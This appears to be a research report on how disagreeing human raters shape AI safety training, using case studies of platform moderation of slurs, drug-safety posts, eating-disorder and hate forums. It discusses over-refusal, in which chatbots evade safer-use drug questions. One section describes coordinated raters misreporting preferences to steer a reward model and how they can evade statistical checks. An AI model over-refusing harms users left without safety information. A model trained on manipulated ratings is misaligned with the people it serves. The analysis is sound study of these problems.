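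### How much group membership explains

Researchers usually measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. If raters use two labels equally often, a pair of them would disagree half the time by chance. In that case, an alpha of 0.8, which many researchers consider high, means that a pair disagrees 10% of the time, and an alpha of 0.2 means 40%.

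Alpha can mislead when nearly every item draws the same response. Suppose a developer tests the minority in case A only on pairs that set frank advice against a refusal. Each member picks the advice 90% of the time, so two members agree on 82% of pairs. But chance would produce the same 82% among people who pick one option that often, so alpha is 0 despite the shared preference. If the developer adds equally many pairs on which the group picks the contested answer only 10% of the time, alpha rises to 0.64. A test of agreement therefore needs both pairs on which the group favors the contested answer and pairs on which it rejects it.

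Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built a dataset called DIVE to find out whether demographic groups see harm differently. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of nearly equal size, each combining a gender, one of three age bands and one of five ethnicities (young Black women, for example). The raters judged 1,000 AI-generated images, each paired with its prompt, and raters from 20 to 30 of the groups judged each pair. Overall agreement was only 0.24, though the researchers had deliberately favoured images that divided raters trained in safety policy.

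Each rater scored how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it. Black and White raters differed most. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 57% probability of giving a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 55% for women against men and 50.3% for the youngest raters against the oldest. For harm to others, it fell to 53% for Black against White raters and 52% for women against men. Because the groups differed more over what harms them than over what they expect to harm others, the size of a "group preference" can depend on which question a developer asks.

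To measure each group's cohesion, Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement among its members by their agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole, about 1.4 for those under 28 and 1.3 for those aged 28 to 43. It was 1.06 for those aged 44 and over, which chance could explain. Dividing Black raters by age therefore revealed two cohesive groups within a less cohesive one. A high ratio doesn't show that members agree much, since a group with an internal agreement of 0.28 and an agreement of 0.20 with outsiders would also score 1.4.

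Small average differences can still change verdicts. One simulation drew five raters from one ethnic group and five from all the others. Of the 450 images about bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (5% or 6%) that the other raters would pass. A pooled verdict would probably miss these images.

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recorded much more about each person. They had 100 Americans each rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They also asked about ten background characteristics, including education, politics and experience of online abuse, and measured values, moral attitudes and empathy. They used mostly borderline prompts to study disagreement.

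| What the statistical model uses | Share of variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Background and psychological traits | 2.3% |
| The same traits and their combinations | 6.9% |
| Features of the prompt, such as physical danger or harm to a child | 27.3% |

Experience of online toxicity was the trait that most strongly predicted higher harm ratings. Race, income, religion and sexual orientation added nothing significant by themselves. Combinations of traits explained three times as much of the variation as separate traits did; for instance, political differences grew with raters' experience of online abuse. Li and colleagues point out that the traits could not have explained much, because ratings vary mostly between prompts rather than between people. Even so, a developer who knows only a rater's demographic group knows little about how that person will judge a borderline request.

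GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings more accurately when it was given 100 of their other ratings (an average error of 19.6 points) than when it was given the crowd's average ratings (25.4 points). Some of this gain may come from how people use the scale, since a person who scores everything ten points high becomes easier to predict without having unusual values. But the gain suggests that many raters judge consistently in ways that their demographic groups don't capture. None of these datasets records drug use, so a search by demographics might not find a group in case A even if the minority is real.

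### Disagreement among people a slur targets

Developers often ask members of an insulted group to judge reclaimed slurs, assuming that insiders know what counts as abuse. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether insiders agree with one another. They chose 100 social media posts for each of three words: the f-word for gay people, the n-word for Black people and the b-word for women. Raters from the relevant community answered questions about each post, including whether the use was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation system to report it. They answered first as if the writer belonged to the community, then as if the writer did not.

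The table gives alpha for three of these questions. It also shows the gaps between the raters and Perspective API, Google's automated tool for scoring abusive text. Each gap is the average distance between the share of raters who would report a post and the tool's score for an attack on identity, both from 0 to 1.

| | F-word | N-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, overall | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
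| Alpha, is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Alpha, report if the writer is an insider? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Alpha, report if the writer is an outsider? | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Gap from Perspective API, insider | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Gap from Perspective API, outsider | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Agreement was low on every question. The overall figures are roughly averages over the seven questions, some of which raters found very hard, such as choosing between two kinds of reclamation. The question about reporting insiders matters most for a reward model, and agreement on it was about equally low in all three communities.

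The alpha of −0.06 is harder to interpret. Both people interviewed about the n-word thought that only Black people should use it. If most raters would report nearly any use by an outsider, that agreement would itself push alpha to about zero. The small gap of 0.14 fits this reading, since Perspective API gave every post with the n-word a score of at least 0.40. The tool's scores were much closer to these raters' judgments of outsiders' use than of insiders' use, so it would tend to flag speech between Black users that the raters would leave alone.

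Only 21 people completed the task, six to nine for each word, and all came through networks for Black people, queer people and women who work in AI. Chance and colleagues don't claim that these raters represent their communities. The raters received no training and saw the posts without the surrounding conversation, so some of their disagreement is about facts. One rater took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another saw no meaning in it. But the interviews also revealed differences that more context wouldn't remove. A trans participant regarded the f-word as belonging to gay men and did not reclaim it, and others traced their views to where they grew up or to the history they had learned since.

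The study is weak evidence about how much the members of any community disagree, but it is strong enough to reject the assumption that a few insiders can define the community's standard. If the disagreement holds in larger samples, a reward model trained on "the community's" ratings of a reclaimed slur would poorly reflect many members' views.

### The same judgement on different scales

Two people can rank a set of images identically by harm even though one uses the whole scale from 0 to 4 and the other rarely goes above 2. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) proposed two measures that help separate such scoring habits from differences in judgement. Both compare a group's scores with a reference label of safe or unsafe for each item.

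The first measure, weighted recall area, is the chance that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one. It captures broad distinctions. The other, monotonic precision area, tests whether items are more likely to be unsafe at each higher score. Suppose that, of the items a group scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% respectively are unsafe according to the reference. The share rises at every step, and the measure is 0.67 out of 1. If the shares are instead 10%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 90%, the three middle scores are interchangeable and the measure falls to 0.53.

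When the DIVE ratings were compared with labels from trained raters, East Asian and Latinx groups had the lowest monotonic precision but separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups did. Much of the difference lies in how these groups use the middle of the scale, so a developer who compared raw scores might wrongly conclude that they hold a different view of harm. When the ratings were compared with those of the rest of the crowd, Black groups scored lowest on both measures, which suggests that their view of harm does differ.

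Which group looks unusual depends on which raters serve as the reference. Black raters differed most from the crowd but not from the trained raters. Mishra and colleagues suggest this may be because the written guidelines cover harms to marginalised groups that the crowd overlooks. The measures can't be used to determine why a group differs, and the researchers warn against using them to exclude anyone. They advise reading the items on which a group differs from the reference before deciding how to weight its ratings.

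### Misreading a rule or rejecting it

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, infer the rules that each rater seems to follow. Their annotator policy models work in four steps:

1. Compile a list of concepts relevant to safety, such as "mentions a weapon" or "the model changes the subject".
2. Mark which concepts each conversation contains.
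3. For each rater, find a short set of rules that reproduces the rater's labels, in the form "unsafe if these concepts occur together".
4. Compare these rules with those learned from another rater, a group or the experts.

In a test, rules of this kind reproduced 71% to 83% of the labels from five language models. The researchers also instructed GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The learned rules reflected these instructions, relying on drugs in the first run and weapons in the second.

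Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to the 350 DICES conversations. The instructions told raters to judge only the chatbot's last reply, but some raters' rules depended on what the user had said, so they had marked safe replies as unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues class this as misunderstanding the task. Other raters marked a reply as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting to a hateful remark. The written policy didn't say whether changing the subject was enough, so those raters had filled a gap in it. Groups also differed. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot answered warmly and moved on to Mount Everest, Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe and older raters tended to accept it.

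People still have to interpret the rule that the method finds. A rater who marks a mild reply to a racist user as unsafe may have misread the instructions, or may have understood them and thought that a decent chatbot would have objected. Both produce the same labels. Repeat-item tests can't distinguish the two because, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes, somebody who misunderstands a criterion can apply it very consistently. The developer has to restate the instruction and see whether the labels change.

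The design also serves some minorities better than others. Its rules can only make a conversation count as more unsafe, so a group's view that something is harmless appears only as a missing rule. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority. This would protect people who notice harms that others miss, such as the targets of the joke in case B if they are among the raters. The minority in case A would gain nothing, because it wants one of the majority's rules removed.

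### Strategic and malicious ratings

Raters who know how a developer combines their choices may exaggerate their preferences, and when the choices are pooled, the larger group can shift the result more by doing so. If the majority in case A always picked the refusal instead of 90% of the time, the frank advice would win 18% of comparisons instead of 26%. With a KL weight of 0.5 and a starting model equally likely to give the advice or refuse, the trained model would then give the advice in about 5% of answers instead of 11%. If only the minority exaggerated, the figure would rise from 11% to 13%.

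In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked whether a better method could remove the temptation to misreport. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting. Existing methods are not strategyproof, including the max-min training that Chakraborty and colleagues introduced. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can ruin the result for everybody by claiming to care greatly about a feature that matters to nobody. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes this damage as a loss that the misreporting rater imposes on others.

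Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k raters, a strategyproof method (one that no rater can manipulate) can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. This follows from an older theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, both of which can produce terrible results for nearly everyone.

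As a compromise, they estimate how much weight each rater gives to each feature of an answer and train on the median weights. If the model can vary the features independently, raters gain less by lying about their preferences as each rater supplies more comparisons. But if the median stops a coordinated 20% of accounts from shifting the model towards frank drug advice, it also stops 20% of raters who sincerely prefer such advice from doing so.

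Comparisons alone can't separate sincere raters from strategic ones. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' mathematical model, a strategic rater labels the pairs as a sincere person with different tastes would. The resulting data have the same distribution, so no statistical test on those labels can identify the strategic rater. An organised group can also pass the usual checks by rating slowly, repeating its choices and agreeing closely. High agreement might even be a warning sign, because members of real communities often disagree with each other.

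The useful evidence comes from outside the labels. A developer can invite people at random instead of accepting volunteers, which makes it hard for an organiser to fill the pool, and can look for accounts that signed up together or gave reasons in the same words. It can also test a rule using a measure from auction design called regret, which An and Du describe as the most a participant could gain by lying. Estimating regret requires a search for the most profitable lie, and a search that misses it makes the rule look safer than it is.

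### What to establish before modelling a group

The developer should first check whether the preference replicates on new items, particularly if it found the group by clustering people who rate alike. Clustering guarantees some agreement on the ratings used to form the clusters. If 1,000 people click at random on five pairs, about 31 will pick the frank advice every time and look like a unanimous group, but they will split about evenly on five new pairs. The developer should write down what it expects the group to prefer, test the group on new questions some weeks later, and recruit new members to see whether they choose the same way.

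The new items should also help distinguish between the possible explanations. Reversing the order of the answers and rewording them would expose improvised choices. Pairs from other areas would identify raters who misunderstood the task, because someone who thinks they should mark the more harmful answer will also choose bomb-making instructions. In case A, the developer could pair accurate, frank advice with equally frank advice that gets the dose wrong. Raters who want to reduce the risk of taking a drug should reject the advice with the wrong dose.

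The developer should next examine raters' reasons, which can reveal a misreading that no pattern of choices would. DIVE's raters left 5,372 comments explaining their scores. But people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, and an organised group can prepare its explanations. The developer should therefore test a stated reason by changing the answer and asking raters again. If they say they chose the frank advice for its overdose warning, they should no longer prefer a version without it.

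Finally, members should agree with one another on a mixed set of items, and more than they agree with outsiders. If they don't, as the small study of reclaimed slurs suggests, the developer has no group standard to put in a reward model, and giving the group its own model would let some members overrule others. The raters in case B might well pass all these tests. The developer would then know that they sincerely enjoy demeaning jokes, but would still have to decide whether that enjoyment should count.

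## Who is harmed when a community's standard or the platform's rule prevails

Whether a sincere preference should count depends partly on who gets hurt if it prevails and who gets hurt if it doesn't. Social media platforms have years of experience with this, because they write rules for everybody and some communities want to say things that the rules forbid or seem to forbid. The platform's rule corresponds to a developer's safety policy, and the community corresponds to the minority raters. Unlike ratings, these disputes leave some evidence of what happened to people afterwards.

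### Reclaimed slurs

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes posts that attack or describe people with slurs. It makes an exception for people who use a slur about themselves or in an empowering way, as long as their intent is clear. As written, this exception gives communities that reclaim slurs most of what they want, but problems have arisen in how it is applied.

In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer life in Arabic culture posted pictures of words used to insult effeminate men, with the stated aim of reclaiming them. Meta removed the post, restored it on appeal, removed it again after another user reported it, and restored it after an internal review. The Oversight Board, a body that reviews Meta's decisions, called the removal a clear error and noted that three moderators had made it. The Board recommended that Meta regularly consult the minorities that slurs target,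 country by country.

The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five more posts that Meta removed, all from 2025. In one, a drag performer in Greece described their own walk and clothes with a local equivalent of the f-slur. In another, a user in India told the story of a nineteenth-century revolutionary whose name, Chamar, is also a caste slur that Dalit communities have reclaimed. Only one of the five was in English. In its own *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), Meta acknowledges that it removed all five in error and reinstated them after the Board raised them. The Board had earlier asked Meta to prioritize human review of appeals based on an exception to its rules, and Meta was still studying whether this was feasible.

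These appeals show that a developer can write the right exception into its policy and still fail the people it was meant for. Because the appeals were selected, they don't show how often Meta gets such posts wrong. A wrongful removal harms the speaker and others who would have read the post. The Board points out that social media may be one of the few outlets for gay and transgender people in countries that punish them.

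Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested whether language models can tell these uses from abuse. They started with tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and kept those that contained a slur and seemed friendly or neutral but had received a high toxicity score from an automated tool. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, then filled each blank in turn with eight terms, from "queer" to much harsher words, to produce a dataset called QueerReclaimLex.

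Two of six gender-queer raters scored each post, once as if the writer belonged to the group that the slur targets and once as if the writer did not. The raters called 15.5% of posts harmful if written by an insider and 82.4% if written by an outsider.

Part of that gap comes from the definition of harm the raters were given. It counted stereotyping, attacking or silencing a minority as harmful only when an outsider did it. Insiders' posts were harmful only if they caused a reasonable fear of injury or defended an oppressive system. The researchers also removed 88 posts on which the two raters had given opposite scores, so the figures don't show how much insiders agree with one another. The smaller study of three reclaimed slurs found that they often disagree. The figures do show that the same sentence can need opposite labels depending on who wrote it.

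The table shows how well three language models flagged harmful posts by insiders. Precision is the share of flagged posts that the raters also thought harmful, and recall is the share of harmful posts that the model flagged. In the last two columns, the researchers told the model that an insider had written the post and gave it four worked examples with explanations.

| Model | Precision, text alone | Recall, text alone | Precision, with author and examples | Recall, with author and examples |
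|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 18% | 97% | 31% | 90% |
| LLaMA 2 | 19% | 90% | 40% | 78% |
| Mistral | 24% | 65% | 32% | 28% |

Without help, each model was wrong about at least three-quarters of the insider posts it flagged. Information about the author made the flags more accurate, but most were still wrong. Telling the models only that an insider had written the post, without the examples, helped little.

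The models did even worse on 464 posts whose wording, such as "us", made it clear that an insider had written them. On these posts, no model scored above 0.24 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1. The recall rates imply that only about 15 of the 464 posts were harmful, so even a modest number of false alarms would pull F1 down. But GPT-3.5's results imply that, given the text alone, it flagged more than half of the harmless posts.

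Dorn and colleagues also tested two specialised toxicity classifiers, Perspective API and Detoxify. These made the opposite mistake as well, missing more than half of the posts that the raters thought harmful if written by an outsider. Gender-queer users therefore lose their own posts and still see abuse from others. All five models are now old, and newer ones may read context better, but no model can infer a writer's identity from a sentence anybody could have written.

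### Offensive speech as resistance

Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* that slurs used without contempt by insiders can do good, and are not merely harmless. Their main example is the mock insults that drag queens trade, which build solidarity and prepare people for real abuse by letting them practise with the same words among friends. A rule that treats these insults as harmful takes away something that helps people cope with abuse from elsewhere.

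Díaz and colleagues separate four roles: the person who produces the words, the person who receives them, anyone else who sees them, and the person or group they target. When two drag queens insult each other in public, the speaker, the recipient and the target all belong to one community, but the onlookers may be anyone. Researchers call this problem context collapse. An onlooker who doesn't know the convention sees only abuse, and so does a rater who gets the post without its thread.

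An obvious weakness of the argument is that any group can describe its insults as resistance. The raters in case B might say they are defying a humourless majority. Díaz and colleagues answer that consent between speaker and listener isn't enough. They give the example of two homophobes who happily exchange slurs about gay people, which they decline to protect because the target is outside the conversation. Case B fails for the same reason, even if the group sincerely enjoys its jokes.

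They are less helpful on where tolerance should begin. They suggest allowing offensive language if it verifiably causes no harm, but nobody can verify that about a public post. They acknowledge that a newcomer to the drag scene may mistake a mock insult for malice, and that some members don't take part in the practice. A developer who applied the condition strictly would allow almost no offensive language. It is more useful to ask who the target is, because a rater can often tell from the text.

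### Forums for people who use drugs

Reddit has hosted a long-running version of the dispute in case A. The site consists of thousands of forums called subreddits, which volunteer moderators run under Reddit's general rules. Wang, Clarke and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven moderators from three drug-related subreddits for *Critical Challenges in Content Moderation for People Who Use Drugs (PWUD)*. The largest of these subreddits had over a million subscribers.

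The moderators wanted members to be able to discuss dosage, dangerous combinations and contaminated supplies without condemnation. Reddit's rule forbids using the site to trade in drugs, and the moderators said Reddit had closed many forums for breaking it. To protect their own forum, they adopted a stricter version, which bans mentioning a seller or posting anything that would make drugs easier to get. Users who break it can expect a long or permanent ban.

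The stricter rule can harm members. One moderator argued that before Reddit began enforcing its ban in 2017, reviews of sellers had warned people about bad batches and scams. Automated filters add to the harm by removing posts by mistake. A filter meant to remove questions about where to buy heroin on holiday can also remove a report from somebody who took heroin on a past holiday. Another filter, for posts about drug tests, took down a question about how long a substance stays in the blood. Another moderator described such mistakes as an unwelcome compromise that was safer than losing the forum.

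Some of this loss is probably worth accepting. Reviews that warn people about one seller also direct them to another, and the moderators themselves ban talk of prices because scammers contact anyone who seems desperate to buy. An open market would harm new and younger users as well as the experienced ones who read the reviews. Reddit does allow members to discuss where to get scales, test kits and clean syringes. A chatbot's safety policy could likewise allow help with finding equipment that makes drug use safer, but not with finding the drugs.

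The moderators also enforce safety standards that the platform never asked for. One described removing a comment that recommended a dangerously high dose of an opioid to a beginner. Another reported a consensus that recreational use of diphenhydramine, an allergy drug that children can easily get, is incompatible with reducing harm. So the community doesn't want every kind of drug advice, and a rating form that only asks raters to choose between "frank advice" and "refusal" would miss the distinction its moderators care about most.

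Seven interviews, mostly in writing, can't establish how many overdoses the forums prevent or cause. The moderators were judging their own work, and Wang and colleagues didn't interview members. The study is better evidence that when a company threatens to close a whole forum for breaches of a rule, its moderators will remove lawful and useful posts to stay well within the rule.

### Drug alerts that platforms removed

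*Pill Testing Groups Silenced by Meta and TikTok*, an April 2026 statement by the Australian Injecting & Illicit Drug Users League (AIVL), lists actions the platforms took against organisations in Australia and New Zealand that test drugs and warn the public. Pill Testing Australia lost posts on Facebook and Instagram, and TikTok banned it. Instagram suspended CanTEST, a service in Canberra, for a week. In New Zealand, Facebook repeatedly took down KnowYourStuffNZ's page and permanently banned its communications lead, after the group warned that someone was selling a dangerous stimulant as MDMA.

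Meta removed a post warning about strong MDMA and about nitazenes, opioids that can be more potent than fentanyl, three days before a music festival in Canberra, and rejected the appeal. The people at risk were festivalgoers who might have taken less or avoided a particular pill if they had seen the warning. AIVL adds that paramedics and emergency departments also read these alerts. Nobody has measured whether the removal led to an injury, but leaving the post up seems unlikely to have hurt anyone.

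In *Tech giants slammed for censoring party-drug alerts*, a report for the news agency AAP, Murray confirmed the complaint with Pill Testing Australia's executive officer, who thought the moderation systems couldn't consistently recognise posts with a public health benefit. The report includes no reply from Meta or TikTok. KnowYourStuffNZ, whose work is legal in New Zealand, said in a press release on Scoop that Meta had not answered its repeated attempts to contact it.

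In *Our Approach to Illicit Drugs and Supporting Communities* (2024), Meta accepts that it may remove too much drug content because it considers removing too little worse, and promises to restore harmless posts quickly once it learns of them. The rejected festival appeal doesn't fit that promise. TikTok's decisions seem no more consistent. An AIVL representative told Sydney Criminal Lawyers that the platform had banned and reinstated Pill Testing Australia several times without consistent reasons.

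AIVL blames automated systems, but the written rule may be at fault too. Meta's *Restricted Goods and Services* bans instructions for using drugs, and advice to take a smaller dose is arguably an instruction. For "high-risk" drugs such as heroin and fentanyl, the policy allows discussion of scientific and medical merits, including in public service announcements. It lists no such allowance for "non-medical" drugs, a separate category for substances people take to get high. If Meta classes MDMA as non-medical, a moderator who followed the text exactly could remove a dosage warning, and a better classifier would only enforce the same mistake more reliably.

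AIVL asked Australia's online safety regulator to make the companies restore the accounts, and wanted human moderators to review public health posts before any automated removal. It was still campaigning on the issue in November 2026.

### Communities that promote eating disorders

Some communities want material that worsens their members' illness. On forums that promote anorexia or bulimia, members share methods for extreme weight loss, ways of hiding it, and pictures of very thin bodies as motivation. These forums also offer company and sympathy to people who feel that nobody else understands them. As in case A, most of the risk falls on members who asked for the content.

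In *Detrimental Effects of Online Pro–Eating Disorder Communities on Weight Loss*, Feldhege, Moessner and Bauer (2021) followed 1,170 users of one such subreddit, r/proed, over 15 months. Users could display their height, current weight and goal weight beside their names. The researchers tracked these figures and converted the weights to body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A BMI below 18.5 counts as underweight.

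The users started with an average BMI of 22.3, well within the healthy range, and an average goal of 18.6. Their BMI then fell by a predicted 0.087 points a week. For a person 1.65 metres tall, this is about a quarter of a kilogram a week, or nearly six kilograms over the 25 weeks that the average user took part. Users who were more active lost more weight. Even users who started with a BMI below 17 lost weight. On average, users also lowered their goals over time.

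Feldhege and colleagues conclude that the results strongly support a harmful effect, but the study had no comparison group. People who join a forum about losing weight may be about to lose it anyway, and those whose diets are working may post more. All the weights were self-reported, and the analysis left out more than three-quarters of the users who had displayed their weight, mostly because they had displayed it only once. Still, continued weight loss among people who were already dangerously thin is a serious warning sign, whatever started it. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* summarises a survey of young patients with eating disorders in which 96% of those who had visited sites promoting the disorders reported learning new ways to lose weight or purge.

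Reddit banned r/proed in November 2018 for content that encourages physical harm. In *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024) later compared discussions of eating disorders on three platforms, using 2.6 million posts from Twitter (now X), about 15,000 TikTok videos, and a sample from 46 subreddits. On Twitter, which moderated this material least, they found close-knit groups that glorified anorexia and had few links to anyone else. Discussions on Reddit and TikTok were more focused on recovery. Users vented and received emotional support in similar ways on all three, so the stricter platforms don't seem to have lost that support.

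This comparison can't show that moderation made anybody healthier. The Reddit data start in 2019, after the ban on r/proed, so they cover the forums Reddit had allowed to remain. Members who left the site aren't in the data. The platforms also differ in format and in the users they attract. The finding that support survived is more persuasive than the finding that harmful posts were rarer, because a platform that removes harmful posts will have fewer of them by definition.

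Crude bans can also backfire. Wang and colleagues cite research on Instagram, which blocked certain hashtags about eating disorders. Users switched to misspelled versions, and the posts under the new tags were harder to find and often more harmful. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* reports research concluding that censoring eating disorder sites isolates sufferers further.

These users and the drug users in case A both consent to a risk to their own bodies, so Mill's harm principle, applied mechanically, would protect both. But the answer affects their risk differently. Someone who is going to take a drug tonight is safer knowing the dose, while someone with anorexia who learns a new method of purging is in more danger. Harsanyi's informed preferences support the same distinction, since an illness that distorts how people see their own bodies makes it doubtful that they would endorse the wish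 on careful reflection. A developer could therefore ask the people who label harm to compare the reader's likely situation with and without the answer, and could train the model to respond with sympathy but leave out the methods.

### Forums closed for hate

Case B has precedents in two forums that Reddit closed in 2015 for breaking its policy against harassment. Members of r/fatpeoplehate mocked fat people, and members of r/CoonTown shared contempt for Black people. The members wanted to keep amusing one another, but the forums harmed people who had no say in them. When Reddit closed the forums, the members lost a pastime and a place to meet.

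Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, analysed more than 100 million Reddit posts and comments to find out what the closures did. They built lists of hateful terms typical of the two forums and compared the members with similar users elsewhere on the site. More member accounts than expected stopped posting on Reddit altogether. Those who stayed cut their use of hateful terms by at least 80%. Many moved to other subreddits, where the amount of hate speech didn't change significantly.

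This is good evidence that a group's setting affects what its members write. If the members' tastes had been fixed, the forums they moved to would have become more hateful. But word lists miss coded insults, and the study couldn't follow people who left Reddit. It also didn't measure whether the people the members had mocked were any better off.

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) studied r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, which both moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both communities became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but signs of hostility and radicalisation increased among the users who moved from r/The_Donald. Removal seems to reduce a community's reach, at the risk of making the remaining members more extreme. Most outsiders benefit because fewer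 people come across the contempt, but a smaller and angrier group could still do more harm to the particular people it targets.

Mild rules don't always avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues mention a study in which hate speech increased, apparently as a backlash, after a modest policy against inciting hatred was introduced.

### Three levels of rules

Reddit settles these conflicts at different levels. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) studied 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits. They identified norms that nearly all the subreddits enforced, others that some shared, and others specific to a single subreddit. The drug forums illustrate all three kinds.

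| Level | Example from the drug forums | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site | Nobody may use Reddit to trade in drugs | Reddit |
| Shared by some communities | Members may discuss drug use, and the aim is to make it less dangerous | The moderators of those forums, some of whom run several |
| One community | Recreational diphenhydramine use conflicts with the forum's aims | That forum's moderators and members |

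The arrangement lets communities with opposite standards use the same site. People who object to any talk of drugs can stay away from r/Drugs, and its members can have conversations that would break the rules of a forum for schoolchildren. Reddit can also quarantine a forum instead of closing it, which puts a warning screen in front of the forum and keeps its posts out of public feeds.

Local control works best when a community's standard mainly affects its own members and they can look after each other. The eating disorder and hate forums also had local norms, which their members may have followed faithfully, and those norms caused the harm. The people r/CoonTown demeaned had no protection until Reddit intervened, because its members had no reason to protect them and outsiders lacked the power. A community's own standard therefore can't determine how it may treat outsiders.

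A site-wide rule can override a minority as completely as a majority vote can. Reddit's sourcing rule applies equally to every forum, but Wang and colleagues argue that the company wrote it to limit its legal liability and that it conflicts with expert moderators' efforts to keep people safe. The moderators can't vote the rule down or appeal to an independent body, and all the harm from a mistake falls on them, since their forum may disappear. Platform juries would give communities some say over such rules, but would raise the usual difficulties of selecting jurors.

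The middle and bottom levels depend on people. At the time of the study, 18 volunteers moderated the three drug forums. One said they wanted recruits who knew something about drugs and would be active at least four days a week. Without that expertise, a community's local standard would in practice be whatever its keyword filter caught.

### How a chatbot differs from a forum

A reward model could copy the three levels, with a shared cost model at the top and group reward models beneath it. But Reddit's version relies on boundaries between communities. Somebody who posts in r/Drugs has chosen to go there, can read its rules, and has a history that the moderators can check. A general assistant may know nothing about the person asking, and its answer can end up anywhere.

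The QueerReclaimLex figures show how much the missing information matters. Suppose a model must label posts like those in the dataset without knowing who wrote them, and insiders write a share s of them. The chance that a given post is harmful is then

0.155 × s + 0.824 × (1 − s)

This is above one half whenever insiders write less than about 48% of the posts. The most accurate single label for a typical post is then "harmful", which is wrong for most of what insiders write. If insiders write more than that, the most accurate label is "harmless", which misses most of the outsiders' abuse. Collecting more ratings can't fix this, because the raters need to know who is speaking and aren't in doubt about the posts themselves.

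An assistant has some options that a moderator lacks. It can ask a question before answering, such as whether the user wants help with their own writing. The user may lie about who they are, so asking works better where a false answer would do little damage. An assistant can also write its own response rather than only keep or remove what somebody else wrote. If asked about MDMA, it can explain how to test a pill and recognise an overdose without naming a seller, which is close to what the drug forums try to do with their rules.

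A chatbot is not a member of the communities it talks to. When a drag queen uses a slur about a friend, their shared experience with the word makes it friendly. A model lacks that experience, and a user who welcomes the word from friends may not want it from a company's product. The evidence on reclaimed slurs therefore applies directly when a model judges, edits or translates people's own words, but much less when it generates its own. Raters should judge those two tasks separately.

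Forum members also correct some of each other's mistakes in public. One of the drug forum moderators used to delete any post by someone mixing opioids with alcohol or sedatives, but came to think it might be better to leave the post up so that several members could reply that the mix was dangerous. Nobody else sees a private conversation with a chatbot, so the model has to give the warning itself, and no moderator can delete its answer if it gives a beginner a lethal dose.

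Refusals are even harder to correct. Meta's wrongful removals came to light because users knew their posts were gone. A person who asks a chatbot for safer-use advice and gets a polite evasion may never learn that better information was available, and has no equivalent of the Oversight Board to complain to. A developer can find such failures only by looking for them, for instance by having drug-checking services write test questions and review the refusals.

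The evidence on closing forums transfers least well to chatbot refusals. Closing r/fatpeoplehate broke up a group whose members had been encouraging one another, and that probably explains much of the fall in hateful language. A chatbot that declines to tell a demeaning joke doesn't break up a group, and the user can still tell the joke to friends or try another company's model. The refusal does protect the joke's targets to some extent, because it keeps the developer from supplying demeaning material in bulk, but a developer shouldn't expect it to change what the group in case B finds funny.

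## What happens to a model when minority ratings are kept in training

Counting a minority's ratings in training may make a model less safe for everyone. The risk depends on whether the minority disagrees about what is harmful or wants content it agrees is harmful. Drug users and parents, for example, may disagree about whether safer-use advice is harmful, while the group in case B might agree that a joke demeans people and still want it. Most of the relevant experiments have tested disagreement about harm, and the most detailed of them found that models trained on every rating became less toxic than models trained on the majority's ratings alone. Researchers know much less about the effects of training on preferences for harmful content. The win rates from max-min training measure how well a model suited each group, not how safe it was.

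### How 1,095 people rated the same answers

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five answers to questions about gender. The questions came from existing tests for harmful and biased content. An uncensored model wrote the answers, sometimes with instructions to reply as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person, so the raters saw both crude and considerate answers.

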